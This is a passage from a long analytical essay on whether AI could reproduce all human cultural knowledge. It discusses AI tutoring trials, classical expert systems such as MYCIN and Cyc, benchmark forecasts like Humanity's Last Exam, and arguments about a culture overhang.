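Neither trial used a system designed to teach, and results are better with systems that are. In a 2025 trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues, 194 physics students at Harvard each took one lesson in class, with group work and an instructor, and another at home with a tutor built on GPT-4. In tests straight after the lessons, the typical gain was about twice as large with the tutor, and most students spent less time on the lesson. The course staff had given the tutor full solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time. The trial is therefore good evidence that a model can deliver a lesson well, but weaker evidence that it can decide what a student needs to learn.

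A tutor also has an easier task than the chatbots in the medical trial. The teacher has already set the problem, so the student doesn't have to know which facts to mention.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues measured practice and learning separately in a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. The students then sat an exam without any help. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent worse than the group without AI, while those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as that group.

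The ordinary chatbot's answers were often wrong, but the researchers think the main trouble was that students copied them instead of working the problems out. A system can thus state a method and apply it for a student who then learns less than she would have alone. The tutoring version avoided that harm, but its very large advantage in practice didn't carry over to the exam. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that measures only how well people do while using the tutor.

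### Skills that people stop using

Relying on AI could also erode skills that people already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics where experienced doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same months, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

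AI could plausibly keep people from learning a tradition, though. Shalizi says that people ordinarily learn a tradition's formulas by immersing themselves in examples and trying to make their own, if possible under someone who already knows how. An apprentice's early efforts may be worth little, because their purpose is to teach the apprentice. An employer who needs only the product has good reason to have AI make it, and may find some years later that nobody has learned to judge whether the AI did it well.

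People have always let some skills go when a technology replaced them, often with good reason, but sometimes they want them back. The people restoring Bengaluru's lakes, for example, now depend on what elderly Neerugantis remember of the work. A model that held a full account of the work would help them a great deal, but Hong and colleagues' trial gives reason to doubt that novices could learn all of it from a screen.

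AI may also reduce what people write down for others. Farrell and colleagues describe an old tension between those who produce information and those who distribute it, since distributors profit from getting it cheaply. Language models learned much of what they can explain about code from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that posting on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Many of those questions presumably now go to chatbots, and the answers stay in private conversations where other programmers can't find or correct them.

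## What would it mean for expert systems?

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice. Computer scientists developed the classical form in the 1960s and 1970s. It applies rules that people wrote by hand after questioning specialists, and the questioning was so slow that it limited what anyone could build. A language model that could state nearly all recorded expertise would remove much of that work, but it wouldn't necessarily make a good adviser. The best-documented early system gave very good advice, but doctors never used it on a ward.

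### How a classical expert system works

The program has two parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, and the inference engine is general software that applies them to a case. A tiny knowledge base on sore throats might contain three rules, which are simpler than real medical guidance:

1. If a swab finds group A streptococcus bacteria, the patient has strep throat.
2. If the patient is allergic to penicillin, penicillin is unsuitable.
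3. If the patient has strep throat and penicillin is unsuitable, recommend clarithromycin.

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether to prescribe clarithromycin. The engine looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds rule 3, which has two conditions. The first is that the patient has strep throat, which rule 1 can establish from a swab result. No rule concludes anything about swab results, so the engine asks the doctor, who replies that the swab found the bacteria. The engine records that the patient has strep throat. It then uses rule 2 for the second condition and asks about allergies. The doctor answers yes, and the engine recommends clarithromycin.

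Programmers call this backward chaining, because the engine works back from a possible conclusion to the facts it needs. A forward-chaining engine starts with the known facts and applies every rule that fits them. Either way, the program can show which rules it is using. If the doctor asks why it needs information about allergies, it displays rule 2, and then rule 3 if she asks again.

Researchers at Stanford University began developing MYCIN in 1972. It used backward chaining to recommend antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis. Its knowledge base grew to about 450 rules and 1,000 other facts. Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so specialists gave each rule a certainty factor from −1 (disproved) to 1 (proved).

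Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, works through a rule for identifying bacteria. If an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, the rule gives 0.8 support to the conclusion that it belongs to the family that includes *E. coli*. Suppose the stain is certain, the shape has a certainty of 0.8 and the third condition a certainty of 0.6. The engine takes the lowest of the three and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

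certainty = 0.8 × min(1, 0.8, 0.6) = 0.48

A second rule that supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5 removes half of the remaining doubt, which raises the total to 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74.

These numbers aren't probabilities. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's 1984 book, concedes that the numbers mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. They can also overstate the evidence when many weak rules apply. Ten rules that each give 0.3 combine to give 0.97, even if all ten describe the same fever in different words. The team adjusted the rules by hand to deal with such overlaps.

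### Good advice that nobody used

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten sets without knowing that one prescriber was a program.

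| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (% of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65 | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Junior doctor | 45 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's published score was 65 per cent, although later accounts often give 69. On ten cases, it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the trial is good evidence that it matched the specialists but not that it was better than them.

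The raters also disagreed with one another a good deal. For one patient, MYCIN and four raters chose penicillin alone. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. No prescriber could have satisfied all eight, so there may not be a single expert answer to load into a machine.

The team had meant to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978. A consultation took 50 or 60 typed answers, some of which were already stored on other computers in the same building. Doctors couldn't enter an important fact until the program asked for it. The program ran only on expensive research machines and covered only two kinds of infection, so phoning a colleague was easier. *Major Lessons from This Work* also mentions professional pride and legal liability, since a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding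 why may be negligent. The team later said it had been naive to believe that the world would adopt a program that solved an important problem well.

Language models have removed several of these obstacles. People can use a phone to describe a case to a model in their own words, on nearly any subject, but it is still unsettled who is responsible for the advice.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

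A programmer turned what a specialist said into rules for MYCIN, ran the program on a case and showed the specialist the result. The specialist would notice that a rule was too general, and the two would repair it and try again. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls this process, knowledge acquisition, "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems".

The team tried to get around this by building editing tools that let specialists enter rules themselves, but specialists had less time to spare as the subject grew more complex. They also considered having a program read simplified versions of journal articles, but decided that simplifying an article would take as much thought as writing the rules. They had no tool for reconciling the different concepts specialists used, so they appointed a "czar" to keep the knowledge base consistent.

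The process was slow partly because specialists were also checking the rules. They found it easier to criticise a rule when it had just produced strange advice about a particular patient than when they read it in a list. A method that produces the rules without specialists saves their time but loses those corrections.

Even well-tested rules left out what every doctor takes for granted. The computer scientist John McCarthy once deliberately entered into MYCIN that a male patient's sample was amniotic fluid, the fluid around a baby in the womb, and the program accepted it. Someone could have added a rule to prevent this, but nobody could list every such absurdity in advance.

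### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, another computer scientist, thought somebody should write common sense down, so he and Mary Shepherd began Cyc in 1984. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes it as an expert system covering all everyday objects and actions. Cyc includes facts such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. People rarely publish such facts because readers would find them insulting.

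Lenat wanted a machine that could eventually learn by reading, but he thought reading depended on common sense. In "The box is in the pen", for example, a reader knows the pen must be an enclosure, since a box won't fit inside a writing pen. He argued that statistics about which words occur together couldn't settle such cases. His team therefore planned to enter about a million statements by hand, so that from the mid-1990s the program could collect the rest through reading and machine learning.

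The Cyc team later dropped numerical certainty factors for most statements, because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules and those numbers had to be comparable. Cyc instead treats each statement as true by default within a stated context. For example, "You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts" is true in an office but not in an operating theatre. Cyc reaches conclusions by comparing the arguments for and against them.

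Lenat warned against measuring Cyc by counting its statements. Cyc included about a thousand occupations, and one general statement that different professions rarely overlap replaced about a million statements of the form "surgeons are rarely masons". Knowledge in such a system has no natural units to count, and tests of coverage have the same problem.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. By 1995 the team had entered about a million statements in a hundred person-years, and he thought Cyc would soon switch to learning from text. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready for practical use. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu (2025) estimates that the project ultimately took roughly 30 million statements, $200 million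 and 2,000 person-years, and says the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

Liu calls Cyc a failure. Wolfram (2023) calls it "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, though he admits that he never managed to use it. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus doesn't expect Cyc to replace language models, but maintains that machines still need to represent common sense and reason about it, as Lenat wanted.

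Liu is right about the forecast. Language models also undermine Lenat's reason for writing common sense by hand. They learn by predicting text, which is close to the "free-lunch" approach he rejected, yet they usually interpret sentences like the one about the pen correctly. He was right that people seldom state such facts, but a model can learn a great many of them from ordinary prose, much as it learns grammar. Marcus's point still holds, because a model that usually gets such sentences right still can't show which assumptions it used, and it may not use them next time.

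### When the rules become cheap

By Liu's figures, each statement in Cyc cost nearly $7. The GPTKB database from an earlier section cost $14,136 for about 100 million statements, or roughly a seventieth of a cent each. The statements aren't equivalent, since GPTKB's are about named things and about a quarter of them are false or unproven, while Cyc's were meant to support reasoning. But GPTKB's were nearly 50,000 times cheaper, so the gap would still be large after adjusting for these differences. A model with much better coverage could presumably draft a thousand usable rules on meningitis in an afternoon.

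Experts would then have to check the rules. Checking GPTKB at one minute per statement would take about 830 working years, two fifths of the total effort on Cyc. Experts could instead check a sample to estimate how many rules were wrong, but they wouldn't know which of the remaining rules were wrong. Even checking every rule separately wouldn't be enough, because individually reasonable rules can combine badly. McCarthy's patient is an example of how odd the results can be.

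Provenance is the record of where a piece of knowledge came from. MYCIN's builders stored each rule's author, date and justification, often with a reference to the literature. A model's weights contain no such record, and a source the model supplies afterwards may be invented.

Updating is easy when the knowledge is a list of rules, because an editor can change one and rerun the test cases. Updating a trained model is harder, since its training data may contain the old advice on thousands of pages and the new advice on only a few. One case in MYCIN's evaluation called for a combination of two antifungal drugs that was then recommended only in recent issues of specialist journals. MYCIN's builders could add that recommendation directly.

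Clinics, tax offices and benefits agencies also need to treat like cases alike, even where either answer would be defensible. An inference engine gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, but a language model may not, as the conflicting advice in Bean and colleagues' medical trial showed.

Liability doesn't depend on how the knowledge got into the program. The European Union's revised product-liability directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats software as a product, so the maker of a defective program may owe compensation for an injury it causes. A court would still have to decide whether the fault lay in the program, the information entered into it, or the doctor's decision to follow its advice.

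### Three designs for one patient

A woman with strep throat tells the clinic that penicillin gave her a rash when she was a child. Guidance on her treatment depends on the kind of reaction she had, because a mild rash is much less worrying than throat swelling, and most people who report a penicillin allergy turn out not to have one when tested.

The simplest design is a language model answering alone. It may well ask about the rash, as a good doctor would, and it can handle details that no rule mentions. If it doesn't ask, its answer will read just as smoothly, so nobody will notice the omission from the answer. It may also give guidance that is several years old or from another country, and the clinic has no text to check it against.

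With retrieval, the model first fetches the clinic's current guideline. The doctor can read the passage behind the recommendation, and replacing the document updates the advice. But the model still interprets the passage anew for each patient, so it may apply the exception for mild rashes in one case and miss it in a similar one. The search can also miss the right page.

In the third design, the model reads the guideline once and drafts rules, and a separate inference engine applies them. A first draft might contain rule 2 from the beginning of this section, which treats every allergy alike. A doctor who reviews the draft can split that rule into one for mild reactions and another for severe ones. Every patient with the same recorded facts then gets the same advice, and the clinic can show which rule produced it. A mistake in a rule will affect every patient the rule applies to, but somebody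 can find and fix it in one place.

The weak point is now turning the patient's words into recorded facts. A person or a model must decide whether "I came out in spots after the pink medicine" counts as an allergy. If a language model decides, some of its inconsistency returns.

Borchuluun Yadamsuren and colleagues compared parts of these designs in 2025 on Section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people exclude some of the profit from selling a home. They had GPT-4o translate the section into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and then refined the result. When asked to find an inconsistency in the section, GPT-4o succeeded with one of three prompting strategies, and adding the Prolog rules to its prompt didn't change that score. When Prolog itself ran the rules, after further refinement with GPT-5, it found the inconsistency and gave the same result every time. So the benefit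 came from having a separate reasoner apply the rules, rather than from showing them to the model. But the test covered only one section of one law, the Prolog version received a good deal of expert attention, and far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o.

Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested a more general version, also in 2025. In their system, language models turn a written policy into formal logic, with optional help from people. When a chatbot later makes a claim about the policy, the system translates the claim into logic several times, compares the translations, and uses a solver to check the claim against the rules. Bayless and colleagues report more than 99 per cent soundness, meaning that the system almost never certified an invalid claim. A system can score well on that measure by certifying very little, so a buyer would also want to know how many correct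 claims it declined to approve. Amazon sells a service of this kind, which is another reason to want an independent test.

### Proposals for a general knowledge resource

Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models in 2023. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI would need, including explaining its reasoning, weighing arguments for and against, and keeping track of context. They thought language models were much more fluent than Cyc but lacked its reliability. In their proposal, a language model could translate English into Cyc's logic and suggest new statements to add to Cyc. Cyc could check the model's claims and generate true sentences to train it on.

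This relies heavily on the language model, which is the less reliable of the two systems. Cyc can check a claim only after the model has translated it, and a proof about a mistranslated sentence is useless. Cyc also can't refute claims about subjects it doesn't cover, such as a small town's bus routes. Outsiders can't easily judge how serious these problems would be, because the Cyc project was always secretive and most of Cyc's contents have never been public.

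More than 50 researchers discussed an open alternative at a workshop in 2025. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared collection of knowledge that people can examine and verify. Each piece would come with its sources and the contexts in which it holds. Engineers could install a module on, say, time or drug interactions as easily as they install a software library. Robot planners and fact-checking systems would be among the first systems to use it. Contributors could use different formal languages as long as they followed common conventions.

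Some of the argument for a curated resource is already dated. Chaudhri and colleagues give examples, such as 3 to the power 73, on which such a resource beats a model's own recall, but a model that can run a line of code gets this right too. They might reasonably reply that this only proves the value of exact tools. A more lasting objection is that somebody has to write the modules and keep them up to date. Chaudhri and colleagues acknowledge that earlier successes depended on a few exceptionally gifted people, and that knowledge in one formalism is hard to move to another. Cyc at least paid people to do this work for 40 years. Language models might do much of the drafting, but they describe the use of these models for foundational knowledge as under-explored.

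In *Large Knowledge Models*, Eric Drexler (2025), an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes storing knowledge in a form that machines use directly. Language models turn text into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Drexler would keep these vectors in a large external store. Each would carry a note of its sources, and developers could add, correct or remove one without retraining the model. AI systems would continually compare the entries, filter out errors, record disagreements and add conclusions that follow from existing entries.

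This would deal with provenance and updating better than weights do, but people can't read a vector. A doctor could open the guideline that an entry cites, but would need a model to translate the entry back into English to check whether it matches. The problem gets worse when the system draws new conclusions from thousands of entries, because the sources may all be sound and the inference still wrong. Drexler argues that turning knowledge back into text degrades it, and he may be right. But for an expert system, losing some nuance seems acceptable if it means that doctors can read the rules and courts can examine them.

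### Would a universal expert system replace specialists?

In its 1970s evaluation, MYCIN matched specialists on written cases. Similar comparisons now cover a large part of office work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Other professionals then compared a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a human expert's without knowing which was which, much as the eight specialists had done with MYCIN.

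In the first results, the graders rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI wrote the test and published the scores of its own models, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but they are still strong evidence against the claim that AI can't produce specialist work.

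Each GDPval task came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model had one attempt. When OpenAI shortened the instructions on some tasks, GPT-5 had to work out more of the context itself and did worse. Specialists do much of their work before the stage at which these tasks begin. For example, a client may ask for a contract, and the lawyer may realise that the client needs to settle a dispute with her brother first. The average also doesn't show how serious the mistakes were. Experts rated about 3 per cent of a sample of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, a category that includes advice that could cause real harm. A profession that handles thousands of cases a day can't ignore such mistakes, even if most answers are good.

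The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tested AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects, typically many hours long, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5 per cent of them. Agents have improved much since, and many failures came from broken or unfinished files more than from lack of knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about today's systems or about coverage. It does show that agents could do much better on separate tasks than on whole jobs at about the same date.

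A universal expert system would therefore probably replace many consultations well before it replaced specialists. It could answer the routine questions that doctors in small clinics now ask colleagues by phone, and some employers would need fewer specialists as a result. The remaining specialists would spend more of their time on unusual cases, checking the system's rules and taking responsibility for decisions. New specialists may struggle with this work if they no longer learn on routine cases as juniors. The system would also depend on specialists for new treatments, such as the antifungal combination that at first appeared only in journals.

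## Could it happen within a few years?

An AI system that has to wait for specialists to publish a new treatment could still catch up with everything they have taught so far. Some people expect that to happen soon. Their case combines claims that earlier sections took one at a time:

1. Developers have already trained models on most of the useful text.
2. Each generation of models recalls more of that text and applies it better.
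3. People and machines can quickly record whatever is still missing.
4. Models that know the answers will soon give them reliably.
5. So within a few years AI systems will be able to reproduce all culturally transmitted knowledge.

Somebody who means only public text doesn't need the claim about recording what is missing, and has a much better argument without it.

### How good are the premises?

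The claim about text was probably false in 2024, when Llama 3's training set was at most 30 per cent of the distinct web text worth using, but it could well become true before 2030. Even then, models wouldn't necessarily have learned what the text contains, because developers discard most of the web before training, and a model trained on a fact only once usually doesn't retain it.

There is strong evidence that models are getting better at applying what they have read. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected 50 theoretical physics problems with unpublished answers. Each would take a leading researcher about a day. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) reports that the pair first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as right on nearly 90 per cent. When they showed the model the human answers to find out where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle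 mistakes in some of them. After checking, they raised its score to 49 out of 50. The model could search the web, but the answers weren't there, so it must have applied methods that physicists teach one another to cases that none of them had written up.

Recall has improved less clearly. In Li's tests, newer models knew no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, so better recall seems to require bigger models, which cost more to run. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, may eventually help measure recall. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models (those that have only been pre-trained) over time and suggested it as a way to track progress. Falling perplexity would show that models were learning more, but because it is an average, a model can lower it by getting better at millions of pages on common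 subjects without learning the only page on a village's irrigation rota.

Recording the missing knowledge looks slow even if everyone agrees to it. SEVA, an Indian organisation that documents farming practices, has collected 8,600 of them at about 260 a year. Collecting as many in three years would take 11 organisations working at that rate, and doing so for each of the world's 7,000 or so languages would take 77,000. This estimate is crude, since some languages have only a few speakers and others have far more than 8,600 practices to record. Software might also change it, because a model that spoke the right language could interview thousands of farmers by phone at once. That seems to be the best hope of recording the knowledge within a few years. The farmers would still have to be willing to talk to the model, though, and a phone call can't convey how a dough should feel. Robots can learn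 some manual skills from demonstrations, but people have to give those demonstrations in real time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably 18 models answer 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. On single attempts, the top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. They averaged 85.8 per cent when a group counted as correct only if the model got every repeat and variant right. Misread images caused 73 per cent of the mistakes, so the mistakes reflect limits in image perception more than in knowledge.

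Small error rates matter most for long procedures. A system that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, will complete 20 steps without an error only 54 per cent of the time. The rates are improving, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress over six months. Models will probably become dependable on what they have already learned. For a fact that a model never learned, however, greater reliability means declining to answer or looking the fact up, and declining to answer prevents a false answer but doesn't increase coverage.

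### The claim that AI would pass human experts within a year

In spring 2026 several news sites reported a much shorter timeline. Asianet Newsable's *AI Could Beat All Human Experts Within a Year, Researchers Warn* (2026) opened by saying that AI "may soon surpass the collective knowledge of human experts". Подмосковье сегодня's headline, *ИИ через год догонит человечество по уровню общих знаний*, translates as "AI will catch up with humanity in general knowledge in a year". Both sites credited the Daily Mail. The original headline appears to have been Mail Online's *AI is just one year away from beating 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, a narrower claim about a single test.

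The prediction came from people at Scale AI, which helped to create the exam. Donaldson (2026), in *Artificial intelligence ready to score full marks*, reports that its researchers think a model could get full marks in about twelve months. Aliyeva (2026), in *AI models are nearing "Last Exam of Humanity"*, names Calvin Zhang, Scale's research lead, and paraphrases him as expecting 100 per cent within months or a year. Подмосковье сегодня reports him as saying, in Russian, that it is a matter of months, not decades, which is a much vaguer estimate.

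The English quotations in these reports contain no date. Kate Olszewska, a product manager at Google DeepMind, said of full marks, "I think we could get to it pretty quickly", but only if developers cared about nothing else. Zhang, the most optimistic person in the story, praised the "insane progress" of language models but wasn't predicting that AI would learn everything experts know. According to Asianet Newsable, Zhang expected creativity, judgement and hands-on work such as surgery to remain difficult for AI.

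The reports also left out a qualification. Donaldson quotes Tung Nguyen, who wrote 73 of the exam's questions, as calling it one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and human intelligence. In the fuller quotation published by Texas A&M (2026), where Nguyen teaches, he adds that the gap "remains wide".

The best published result on the original exam's text-only questions was 61.4 per cent in September 2026. Models would have to gain about 6 points a month after that to fulfil the prediction by the end of March 2027, and they have averaged 2.4. A jump is possible, but the prediction will probably fail.

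An earlier one-year forecast has failed. In February 2025 OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web, scored 26.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. McKenna (2025), in *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam*, quotes Frank Downing of the investment firm ARK Invest as writing that the exam "could be saturated within the next 12 months". A year later the record was 48.4 per cent, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

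Live Science reports that experts score around 90 per cent on this exam's questions in their own fields. A classicist would presumably do badly on the questions about hummingbird tendons, though, so a model that scores 61.4 per cent overall very likely beats any one person. A panel with a specialist for every subject would still beat the model, and the "collective knowledge of human experts" surely refers to such a panel.

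### Extending the line

The best score on the text-only questions rose from 13.4 per cent in early 2025 to 61.4 per cent about 20 months later, or 2.4 points a month. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach 100 per cent around January 2028.

Test scores rarely rise in a straight line all the way up, because the remaining questions tend to be the hardest. A common alternative assumes that the odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) grow by the same proportion each month. The odds were 0.134/0.866, or 0.155, at a score of 13.4 per cent and 1.59 at 61.4 per cent, so they grew about tenfold in 20 months, or 12 per cent a month. The table extends both patterns from September 2026.

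| Score | If the score rises 2.4 points a month | If the odds grow 12 per cent a month |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| 90% | September 2027 | December 2027 |
| 95% | November 2027 | June 2028 |
| 99% | January 2028 | August 2029 |
| 100% | January 2028 | never |

We can't yet tell from the results which pattern is right. For February 2026 the straight line gives 45 per cent and the curve gives 41, while the record then was 48.4. If that score is comparable with the later one, progress since February has slowed to about 1.9 points a month, which would move the end of the straight line to mid-2028. But the slowdown may not be real, because the two scores come from different models and perhaps different sets of questions.

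For the exam in the first row of the table, disputed answers may limit an honest score to about 85 per cent. Scores above that might partly reflect how much of the exam had leaked.

The line may never get a last point, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test, and the company's index uses HLE-Diamond, the refined set of 1,000 questions. Adding that set's top score of 80.2 per cent to the old line would show a rise of 19 points caused by the change of questions. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives its results only on other tests. The best score on the old questions may already be higher than 61.4 per cent.

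Even if a model genuinely reached 100 per cent in January 2028, that wouldn't show that it covered all culturally transmitted knowledge by then, because it could do so without learning, for example, who speaks first at a particular village's funerals.

### Catching up with culture

The culture overhang argument gives a reason to expect rapid progress that then slows. An overhang is a built-up stock of something useful that a newcomer could exploit all at once, and human culture is such a stock for a machine that can read. Culture is also unusually good material to learn from, because the ideas and methods that survived are mostly ones that people could learn, pass on and combine with others. A machine that learns somewhat as people do should find them easy too. On this argument, AI catches up quickly with what people already know, makes the easier discoveries just beyond it, and then slows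 because it has to work out the rest for itself.

Critics doubt that the limit of existing human knowledge would be a special barrier for AI systems. People regularly discover things they were not taught, and a system that learns more from the human record than any person could should be better placed to do the same. AI systems can also rediscover parts of human culture by trial and error, without human examples, and then go beyond them, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go.

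Others accept that there is an overhang but expect it to speed up AI progress. Early language models were trained on good and bad books but couldn't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones, so they gained little from most of that text. Once a system can sort good ideas from bad, it can use all the knowledge in its training text together, and small improvements in its ability to learn might lead to very large gains in what it can do.

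Raju's physics problems provide some evidence about the edge of human knowledge, since their answers were new and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them. But they were well-defined calculations that a person could finish in a day, the kind of nearby discovery that the overhang argument expects to be easy. Raju doesn't plan another set. He says the contributors have already supplied the hardest problems they could, and that only open research remains, for which nobody can write an answer key in advance.

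Mathematics fits the argument less well. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions, and then several hundred other open problems. OpenAI has warned that the results it hasn't formally checked could contain errors. If most of the results are correct, they show no sign of a slowdown at the edge of human mathematics. But mathematics may be a special case, because software can check a proof and a model can learn from millions of attempts entirely on a computer.

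Reproducing existing human knowledge doesn't require going beyond it, so the more relevant part of the argument is that culture is easy to learn because people shaped it for learners like themselves. They shaped some of it for readers, but much of the rest suits a child who stands beside a cook, handles the dough and hears at once when she has got it wrong. A machine that only reads gains very little from culture being suited to hands-on learning, so the argument gives good reason to expect fast progress on textbook knowledge, but much less on practical skills such as making bread.

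An overhang of culture is also different from an overhang of data. Suppose somebody had recorded every conversation and workshop in the world in 1500. A model trained on the recordings would not learn germ theory or calculus, but it might reproduce nearly everything people taught one another at the time. Today there is far more to learn, and the record of how people pass it on has many gaps.

### When human data runs out

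In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit". Silver led work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and Sutton is one of the field's founders.

They say that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the data sources that can "actually improve a strong agent's performance". This is a claim about diminishing returns, and it could be true even if models still lacked much of what people know. A page about one village's water wouldn't improve an agent's performance at mathematics or coding, so models could reach this limit without having learned the page.

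Silver and Sutton want agents to generate their own data by acting and observing the results. They think only this kind of learning can lead to new theorems and technologies, and write that an agent without it becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then produced a hundred million more by working with software that checks each step.

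An AI that only echoed existing human knowledge would fail as a machine for making discoveries, but if it repeated all of that knowledge accurately, it would have full coverage. For example, an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits. A scientist would want it to overturn that belief, but a full account of what people taught one another at the time would have to include it.

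Experience can still help an AI system reproduce knowledge when the feedback comes from the physical world, as when a robot falls off a bicycle. For customs, the feedback has to come from people. Silver and Sutton allow for rewards based on human feedback, such as a user's report that a cake tasted good, but an agent that learned customs this way would again be learning from a community, and only as fast as people were willing to correct it.

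The damage that mistakes can cause is another limit. Harris (2025) reports a discussion between Silver and two particle physicists in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that an agent still learning to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider could send the beam into a wall and melt the pipe. Kyle Cranmer said that trial and error works well when experiments are fast and nearly free, but experiments on real physical systems take time and money. Silver agreed that people should use trial and error where the system can learn from small mistakes.

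Rewards can mislead an agent when harm is delayed. An agent that learned to cook cassava from diners' ratings would soon settle on plain boiling, because the harm from the remaining cyanide appears only years later. The Tukanoan method is the result of very slow trial and error, and copying it from a cook is quicker and safer than repeating that process.

### Forecasts of general AI

The best-known forecasts predict when AI will match people at work or on a list of tests. These are at best proxies for when AI could reproduce all culturally transmitted knowledge, because a system could meet any of these conditions while knowing very little about most villages.

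In February 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that artificial general intelligence could arrive in five years. McKenna, who reports the remark, describes it as a machine with all the cognitive abilities of people. A person with all of those abilities still has to be shown how to gut a fish, so even if such a machine arrived, we wouldn't know from that alone how much it had learned.

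Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two relevant questions. The one on "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The one on the "first general AI system" requires, among other things, passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, solving difficult programming problems and assembling a detailed model car. Its only condition that mainly tests knowledge is a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that leading models had largely mastered by 2025, so the date it is met in full will probably depend on the other conditions, such as the car.

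The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asks when AI could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. The length of programming task that AI can complete has been doubling within months, and if that continues, AI will quickly transform software development. However, programmers record an unusually large share of what they do, and their code can be tested automatically, so progress in programming is a poor guide to progress on knowledge that is neither written down nor easy to check.

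Jad Nohra's prediction, mentioned in the first section, is that around 2030 AI will know the rest of science as it already knows mathematics. This is closer to the question because it is about how much AI will know, though it covers only recorded science.

### How soon for each meaning of "all"

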